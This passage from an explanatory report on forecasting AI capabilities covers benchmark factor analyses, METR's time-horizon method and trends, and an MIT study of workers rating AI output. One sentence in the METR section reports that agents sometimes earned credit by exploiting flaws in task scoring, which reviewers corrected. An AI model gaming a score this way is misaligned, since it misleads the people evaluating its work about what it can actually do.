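Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance (9.53 of 12 units), and the second for only 0.91 units. Parallel analysis kept a single factor because random tables of the same size often produce a second component larger than 0.91 units; the cut-off was 1.57.

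Zhu had written down several predictions before collecting the data.

| Prediction | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The first of three factors carries over 50% of the shared variance | 74.5% | Confirmed |
| A model's release date accounts for at least 30% of the variation in that factor, and for more than in the others | 50.5% | Confirmed |
| Removing the trend over time lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
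| After that, the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Only one factor kept | Failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one overall average | Slightly better | Confirmed, but only with some methods |

The first failure means little, because the result missed the target by a tenth of a point and its 95% range ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per setting, the fall was 24.1 points. Zhu acknowledged that the target came from a misreading of an earlier study but did not change it afterwards.

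The second failure bears more directly on the order in which capabilities arrive. The economic benchmarks formed their own group only when Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, and even then two of the three correlations between factors were about 0.7. If paid work depended on a separate ability, one might expect these benchmarks to group together without that constraint, and AI might become excellent at exams years before it became useful in an office.

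To test the last prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 81%, and the improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks. The factors beyond the first therefore held useful information, although they had been too weak to keep under parallel analysis.

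The two results are compatible because a second dimension can improve predictions even if it is too small to distinguish from chance with only 96 configurations. The extra factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so they don't reflect an ability specific to paid work.

The predictive result is fragile, however. It came from linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors made predictions worse, and by much more than they had helped the linear methods. Zhu gave more weight to the linear results because those methods were more accurate to begin with, but the original plan hadn't specified which method to use. Also, when Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the 11 predictors. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

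### Smaller dimensions

A larger sample can reveal more dimensions. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Parallel analysis, which compares the data with random tables of the same size, indicated five factors. Random tables this large contain only small accidental patterns, so weaker dimensions can pass the test. The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 2026 with only 60 models, using more lenient rules.

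Kearns also found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor, so it partly separates large models from small ones. When Kearns removed what model size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the common pattern remained, although some pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

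The 72% figure depends on which scores were analyzed and how they were processed. When Kearns converted the scores to log-odds, adjusted for guessing, and included model size in the analysis, the single dominant factor was replaced by three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributed this to removing a stand-in for model size. But an analysis that used log-odds and ignored size gave almost the same split, so the switch to log-odds seems to be responsible. In Zhu's data, log-odds had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%.

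At least one smaller dimension has a recognisable meaning. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and the second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

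Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of their predictions. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This is only weak confirmation, since the two analyses used essentially the same data. The pattern fits Anthropic's well-known focus on coding and suggests that a company's priorities can affect which capabilities its models gain first.

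### Why scores rise together

Benchmark scores are correlated partly because models have improved over time. Children's shoe sizes are correlated with their vocabularies because both increase with age, and two unrelated AI skills would be correlated in the same way if both improved every year. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Epoch AI later warned that such correlations will be higher for benchmarks covering a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

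When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still kept only one factor. So the passage of time probably isn't the whole explanation. But models released at about the same time also differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them, and either difference could raise or lower many scores at once.

Companies may also be working on all the tests at the same time. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers fund all of that work because customers want every ability.

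A dangerous capability could improve without anyone working on it in a deep world, but in a contingent world it would improve mainly when someone collected the data or built the practice tasks for it, and a capability that nobody wanted to sell could fall far behind. The Claude pattern is some evidence for the contingent view, because a focus on coding did not make those models exceptional at mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data is also some evidence for it, though companies might spend as much even if training on one task helped with many others.

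Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training, to see whether general ability predicts the results. This is hard because outsiders don't know what companies train on. Training aimed at well-known benchmarks can also raise scores more than it raises the underlying ability.

The benchmarks may also be missing the tasks that would break the pattern. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Zhu's main analysis had no vision benchmark. The leaderboard included one, but requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. Vision was one of the clearest departures from the general pattern that Epoch AI found, so leaving it out probably made the single factor look stronger.

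AI systems can also perform much worse on work that takes many steps and produces a finished product than they do on exams. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which held the record on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, completed 16.1% of the projects successfully. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, although GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's index.

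But progress can be fast even when scores are low. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025 and rose to 16.1% over nine months, a gain of about 2 in log-odds. Another gain of that size would bring the success rate to nearly 60%. AI may therefore be improving at freelance work along with everything else, but from a much lower starting point.

### Two parallel lines

Two perfectly correlated capabilities can still arrive at different times. The table below shows two hypothetical capabilities that each improve by 10 points a year on a scale where zero is the level of a skilled person at that task.

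| Year | Capability A | Capability B | Either one after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −40 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | −30 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | −10 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 1.4 |

On a graph, these are two parallel lines, one 30 points below the other. Capability A reaches human level in year 1 and capability B in year 4. Their correlation is exactly 1, and a factor analysis would find one factor that explains all the variation in scores.

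The last column shows why. Standardising subtracts each capability's average, which removes the 30-point gap and makes the two lines identical. But that gap is the only reason one capability arrives three years before the other. We therefore can't infer the order in which capabilities reach human level, or how far apart they do so, from the size of a general factor.

The Rosetta Stone method keeps this information because it estimates a difficulty for every benchmark. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, models reach 50% on a benchmark two years later than on one that is 28 points easier.

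Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 on mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160, so it is better at mathematics than a typical model with its overall score. The scores don't show whether AI in general is closer to expert level in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI adjusts all the indices to the same level.

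### Saturated tests, revised tests and a narrow evidence base

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, found in 2026 that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be. The leaderboard Kearns used stopped accepting models in March 2025 because its tests had become obsolete. Saturation can make progress seem to stop, and switching to a harder benchmark can make it seem to reverse, since the same model might score 95% on the old test and 40% on the new one.

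Benchmark developers also correct their mistakes. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. Such corrections may invalidate a claim about when AI first solved half of the problems, even though findings about which model is better can still hold.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to measure how much benchmark revisions matter, using METR's 2026 update to its set of tasks. Among seven systems measured with both versions, a twofold difference in task length on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold difference on the new one. Combining the two sets of results without adjusting for this would make progress appear to speed up partly because the test had changed.

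Costa also compared six systems on the exam questions in MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between systems were about 31% larger on MMLU-Pro in raw percentages, but almost the same size on both tests in log-odds. Six or seven systems are too few to settle such questions. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take between 23 and 31 systems.

Costa originally planned to forecast when AI would reach particular milestones and to relate capability to training compute. But only seven of the 62 systems in a sample up to August 2026 had both a published compute estimate and a METR result. Companies with closed models had mostly stopped revealing their compute, and METR's results covered none of the 35 open models in the sample. Forecasters therefore have very little data on whether the capabilities of the most advanced systems improve gradually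 with compute, as opposed to time.

Academic studies don't fill the gap, because many of them test old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models in about 12,700 papers with the best available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 index points behind, or about nine months at the recent rate of progress, and the lag was growing. They had to estimate the testing date for most papers. In the 746 that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median lag was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Even a three-month lag matters when someone cites a paper years later as evidence that "AI" cannot do something.

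The remaining evidence comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample, 52 (73.2%) came from METR. That somewhat overstates the dependence on METR, which reports two figures for each of 26 systems, one for a 50% success rate and one for 80%. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to about 58%. Costa also chose the sample partly to study compute and capability, so it doesn't represent all research on AI progress. Still, results based on the same tasks and method of analysis can share the same errors, and adding more models to the graph would not reveal them.

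## Trends in the length of tasks AI can complete

All 52 METR results that Costa counted are time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no maximum, so researchers can use it to track progress over many years. They can also compare horizons in different fields to estimate how long one capability will arrive after another.

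### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours.

To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do it as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task in the 228-task version of the test. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and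 used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives an AI agent the same instructions and runs it on each task six times (eight in 2025). Reviewers check for runs in which the agent got credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a success curve to the agent's results:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β is how much harder tasks become for the agent as they get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%. The table shows an agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.69, so its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length.

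| Length of task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

An agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time reaches 80% success only on 15-minute tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost exactly this profile in early 2025. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which an agent succeeds at those rates, but not 99% horizons. Measuring those would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

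The shape of the curve relating success rate to task length is an assumption. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that if an agent had the same small chance of failing at every step, its success rate would fall exponentially as tasks got longer. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at about 6% of four-hour tasks instead of 20%.

The curve also averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas the fitted curve predicts about 60% if the attempts are independent. A single task can therefore go from failure to reliable success more abruptly than the average for tasks of its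 length.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

METR timed people who had never seen the project before, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in that time. Someone who already knew the project might need much less, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace two hours of an employee's work. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as one long task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's idea of a long task is work such as fixing a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

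METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR rated tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as changing circumstances and results that a program can't score, and found that agents did worse on the messier ones. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

In *Where's My Ten Minute AGI?* (2025), Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. Many emails depend on what the sender wants or on an earlier conversation. An AI system could write a good reply to a job offer in seconds, but it wouldn't know whether the recipient was interested in the job. Giving it that information might mean recording many private conversations, and improving the AI's writing wouldn't solve the problems this raises.

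Epoch AI's essay also used chess to show how much the choice of task matters. Computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days at chess, based on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to hours, but they could not do a day's office work.

### Growth since 2019

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and gave these estimates:

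| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The doubling time depends on the starting date. It was 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Progress has probably sped up, but the choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent change. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks, compared with 131 on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

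These figures give a rough estimate of how gradually a capability arrives, if a capability is defined as completing software tasks of a given length. For tasks of any one length, the agent in the earlier table would need four doublings to go from a 20% success rate to 80%, which would take about 17 months at 131 days per doubling. Going from 10% to 90% would take a little over two years, compared with fifteen years for chess programs at their long-run pace. The calculation applies only where the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that researchers at MIT found it to be a poor guide across a broad range of job tasks.

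Even within METR's own test, human time predicts difficulty better at some task lengths than at others. METR assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a spline, a curve whose slope can vary, to the results of 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed.

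If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability can raise a system's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, a fifteenfold increase, or almost four doublings. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would therefore be much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who saw only the horizons could mistake the increase from 3 minutes to 30 for a breakthrough.

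The spline predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems, the two methods nearly agreed.

Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of each system's general ability, which they did not convert to minutes, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons once rescaled. METR's graph therefore seems to be a good record of how ability has grown, even though some of the lengths on its axis are misleading. *BRIDGE* (2026), a separate analysis of METR's tasks, also supports the overall relationship between task length and difficulty. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation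 in how difficult the tasks were for AI.

METR treats each human completion time as exact, so errors in those times could also affect its results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as two people's times typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

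The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. Human failures have roughly this effect. METR's professionals succeeded at almost all four-second tasks but only about half of one-hour tasks. Some gave up out of boredom or because the pay rewarded moving on, so not every failure shows that the task was hard. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

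ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which might change the slope of the trend. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. The newest systems' measured horizons would then be too low, and true progress would be faster than METR's trend.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR's estimates are least certain for the most capable systems, because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge them. The 228-task version of its task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

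Having too few tasks of some lengths can also distort the fitted curve. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), shash42 objected to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 test tasks. METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded at about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down. A few more tasks of that length could have changed the estimate considerably.

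Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would have grown to about seven and a half hours over that period, which is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The two estimates are therefore weak evidence of a sudden jump.

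The rise still surprised Cotra, who works at METR and had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March, Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative.

In May, METR added a warning to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model was roughly in line with the trend, but based this partly on information from Anthropic.

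### Other kinds of task

METR's main test can't show whether AI is improving at the same pace on kinds of work outside the test. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine benchmarks in software, science, mathematics, computer use, driving and video.

Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, so when METR couldn't fit a curve to results on individual tasks, it estimated an agent's horizon from the overall score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes, and an agent scores 63% overall. Under the halving rule from the earlier table, a horizon of 20 minutes would imply success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, which average 50% and are therefore too low. A horizon of 40 minutes would imply 89%, 67% and 33%, which average 63%, so the agent's estimated horizon is 40 minutes.

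For these benchmarks, METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, which means the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time task length doubles. When METR tested this shortcut on its own data, the resulting horizons were usually within 25% of the originals. The shortcut worked less well on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose difficulty rises much faster with length. It made modest improvements on that benchmark look large.

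| Kind of task | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | METR's tasks, LiveCodeBench, GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen or web pages | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
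| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | – |

Computer use was far behind but improving at about the same rate, so the gap amounts to a fixed delay, like the parallel lines in the earlier example. The gap is a factor of 50, or about 5.6 doublings. The delay is therefore about 11 months if horizons double every two months, just under two years if they double every four months, and almost three years if they double every six. METR put the delay at about two years.

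Driving doesn't follow this pattern. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months only doubles. The ratio between them grows 16-fold, and the slower one falls further behind every year. A tenfold improvement would take about 13 months at the faster rate and five and a half years at the slower one. A forecast that used a single trend for all AI capabilities would give very misleading dates for driving.

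For some tasks, length hardly affects whether AI succeeds. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure is a poor measure of the model's ability because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job also did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR couldn't explain this, since the jobs resemble the software tasks on which the time a person needs predicts AI success well.

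The comparison is good evidence that capabilities at very different levels can grow at similar rates, but its numbers are rough. Some of the human times were educated guesses. For a mathematics contest, for example, METR assumed that the longest question took five times as long as the shortest. Among the benchmarks METR treated as separate domains, only OSWorld had a very short horizon, so there was little evidence on whether weak areas generally catch up. Benchmark designers may also prefer tasks on which they expect AI to improve soon, which would leave out the fields where progress is slowest. None of the nine benchmarks covered much of the work of managers and nurses, which are among the most common well-paid jobs in the United States.

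The fastest systems may have since closed part of the gap in computer use. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best system completed just over 40% of OSWorld tasks, compared with about 73% for people, and expected AI to pass 85% by the end of that year. But people needed a median of only 112 seconds per task, so even a perfect score would be poor evidence that AI could use a computer for hours.

### Week-long tasks and tests of judgment

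In November 2026 METR published results from a new test with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also added open-ended tasks related to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the longest horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

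That doubling time is about 110 days, between METR's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024, and shows no sign of a slowdown. A 40-hour working week also matches the upper end of the range Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year, although that forecast concerned the older tasks.

If the time horizon in computer use had stayed 50 times shorter than in software, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to about 48 minutes in computer use. That would be long enough for a good deal of office administration, but the AI would complete tasks of that length only about half the time.

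Most of the human times in the new test are estimates, as Faisal notes. Asking people to spend weeks on tasks that many might fail would be slow and expensive. If METR's experts had guessed twice the true length for the longest tasks, models would reach a real 40-hour horizon only one doubling later, or about 3.6 months. Errors that grew with the length of the task would matter more, because they would also change the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If it levelled off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could jump from a week to several months after a small gain in ability. If it rose more steeply, horizons could stall while ability kept growing.

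Models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. One task was to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use in their own work. The researchers scored the designs and found none useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

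Models improved somewhat at designing tests. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" in the new results. METR still wouldn't use any of the designs, so a design can evidently pass that bar without being good enough for real research.

These results suggest that AI can do week-long software tasks before it can reliably judge which research is worth doing, perhaps partly because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. METR saw a similar contrast in Mythos 5. The model solved software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave too much weight to the wrong information. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate weeks-long research projects.

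The size of the gap is much less clear. METR had only a few tests of judgment, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November report, called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Two ratings a year apart show that models improved but don't give a doubling time. So judgment might be trailing software by a fixed delay, as computer use seemed to be in 2025, or falling further behind, like driving.

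In November, METR (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Part of the evidence was a task based on training a small language model quickly. A model can become much better at such work without becoming equally good at deciding what to train. A research project needs both skills, so the distinction matters for forecasts of AI research.

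### Horizons for real work

Data from AI companies suggest that the horizon for their employees' tasks is much shorter. In the same week as METR's report, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original, easily checked tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal figures published by OpenAI and Google to compare horizons at an 80% success rate. As Faisal reports, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's trend were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

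These ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam didn't have METR measurements for the models and inferred them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Employees may also give AI tasks that nobody could complete as written, an objection Naam discusses, while METR removes or repairs such tasks in its test. The direction of the difference still fits METR's earlier work, in which agents did worse on messy tasks and worse still when people judged the whole result.

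If the gap stayed at 33 times, the horizon on real work would trail the one on METR's tests by about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. Four months of data from one company is too little to tell whether it will, especially if employees were also giving the models harder work as they improved.

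A very hard test can hide progress. FrontierMath, for example, would not have shown the difference between GPT and GPT-2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on its index.

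## Workers' ratings of AI on real job tasks

Epoch AI judged six models by one employer's standard. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people in a wide range of jobs whether AI responses to tasks from their own occupations were good enough to use. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses their answers to study whether AI's ability to do such tasks improves abruptly or gradually.

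The researchers compared two patterns. In a *crashing wave*, AI goes quickly from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, in this case tasks of similar length. In a *rising tide*, it improves continuously at many tasks. To tell the patterns apart, the researchers looked at how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, AI can do short tasks easily but can't do long ones, and a small improvement moves only the tasks in between from failure to success. If it falls only slightly, the same improvement raises the success rate a little on tasks of every length.

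### The survey

The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. The researchers had GPT-4 screen 18,786 task descriptions and kept the 62.6% for which it estimated a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to turn the descriptions into assignments of about 150 words, each with all the information needed to do the work. The July 2026 results cover 12,078 assignments based on 6,648 tasks.

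One five-minute assignment was to write three restaurant bills by hand after the till failed, with different taxes on food and alcohol and a half-price starter split between two of the bills. A week-long assignment was to design a nine-month, $150,000 programme to develop future leaders at a manufacturing company.

Five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, each wrote a single response of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the responses from 1 to 9, as a manager would see them. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the responses. A 1 meant someone would have to start from scratch, and 4 to 6 meant the response was useful after editing. A 7 meant it was usable without edits and met the minimum requirements, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's quality, and a 9 meant it was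 better. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as inattention and contradictory answers, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

### What the workers accepted

Workers rated 60% of the responses 7 or higher, 49.7% of them 8 or higher, and 27% of them 9. These figures include responses from many small and outdated models. Among the leading models of each period, the success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

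Success rates also varied between job families, O\*NET's broad groups of occupations, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The study covered only the parts of these jobs that AI can do in writing, so the repair figure excludes physical repairs. The gap between the two families is about 0.8 in log-odds, and leading models gained about 0.41 a year across all tasks. At that pace, legal work would trail repair work by about two years. This is a rough estimate, since only 600 of the ratings concerned legal work and lawyers may rate more strictly.

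Mertens warned against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate now, Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit*. An employee often has to find the relevant information before starting a task, whereas the models received all of it in the assignment.

Task length made surprisingly little difference. When a task was ten times longer, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. In roughly half of the job families, length had no detectable effect.

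They also compared two sources of improvement, larger models and newer ones. The table gives success rates calculated from their fitted curves.

| Comparison | 10-minute task | 17-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Small models to large models | 63% to 73% | 52% to 58% |
| Models from 2023–24 to models from 2025 | 63% to 71% | 49% to 59% |

Larger models did better mainly on short tasks, while newer models did better by about the same amount on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine shorter ones, which a larger model doesn't automatically get. If so, a forecast based only on model size would underestimate progress on long tasks. The comparison is less precise than it looks in the table, because companies don't publish the size of many closed models and the researchers had to guess which group some belonged in.

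### A steep curve and a flat one

On METR's tasks, the log-odds of success typically fall by about 0.6 each time task length doubles. A tenfold increase in length is about 3.3 doublings, so the log-odds fall by about 2.0, compared with 0.27 in the MIT study. A tenfold gain in time horizon means that a system does as well on ten-hour tasks as it used to do on one-hour tasks. If the slopes stay the same, that gain would raise success on one-hour tasks from 50% to about 88% on METR's curve, and from 60% to about 66% on MIT's.

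| Success rate | METR's slope | MIT's slope |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour task | 50% | 60% |
| Ten-hour task | 12% | 53% |
| Ten-hour task after a tenfold gain in horizon | 50% | 60% |
| Ten-hour task after a hundredfold gain in horizon | 88% | 66% |

With METR's slope, a tenfold gain turns a task that AI usually fails into one it completes half the time, while with MIT's slope the same gain is barely noticeable. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, they got a gentler slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, which would lower a 50% success rate to about 25%. Their figure may be lower because fitting one curve to systems of very different strength tends to flatten it. It is still four times as steep as the slope they found for job tasks.

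A time horizon is much less informative when the curve of success rate against task length is flat. The curve for all 41 models crosses 50% at about 100 hours, although they included models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's estimate for GPT-5, one of the newest models in the study, was 3.6 hours. Yet the task length at which the leading models succeeded 80% of the time never exceeded about five minutes. A small rise in a flat curve moves its 50% crossing point a long way, so the horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the MIT study, faster than in METR's, while success rates rose slowly. Mertens and colleagues therefore preferred to measure progress by success rates.

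Based on the doubling times, AI reaches a given success rate on ten-hour tasks about nine months later than on one-hour tasks on MIT's figures, and about 14 months later on METR's if horizons double every 131 days. The studies differ far more on how long AI takes to go from 20% to 80% success on any one task, which is about 20 months on METR's figures and almost seven years on MIT's.

### Why the results differ

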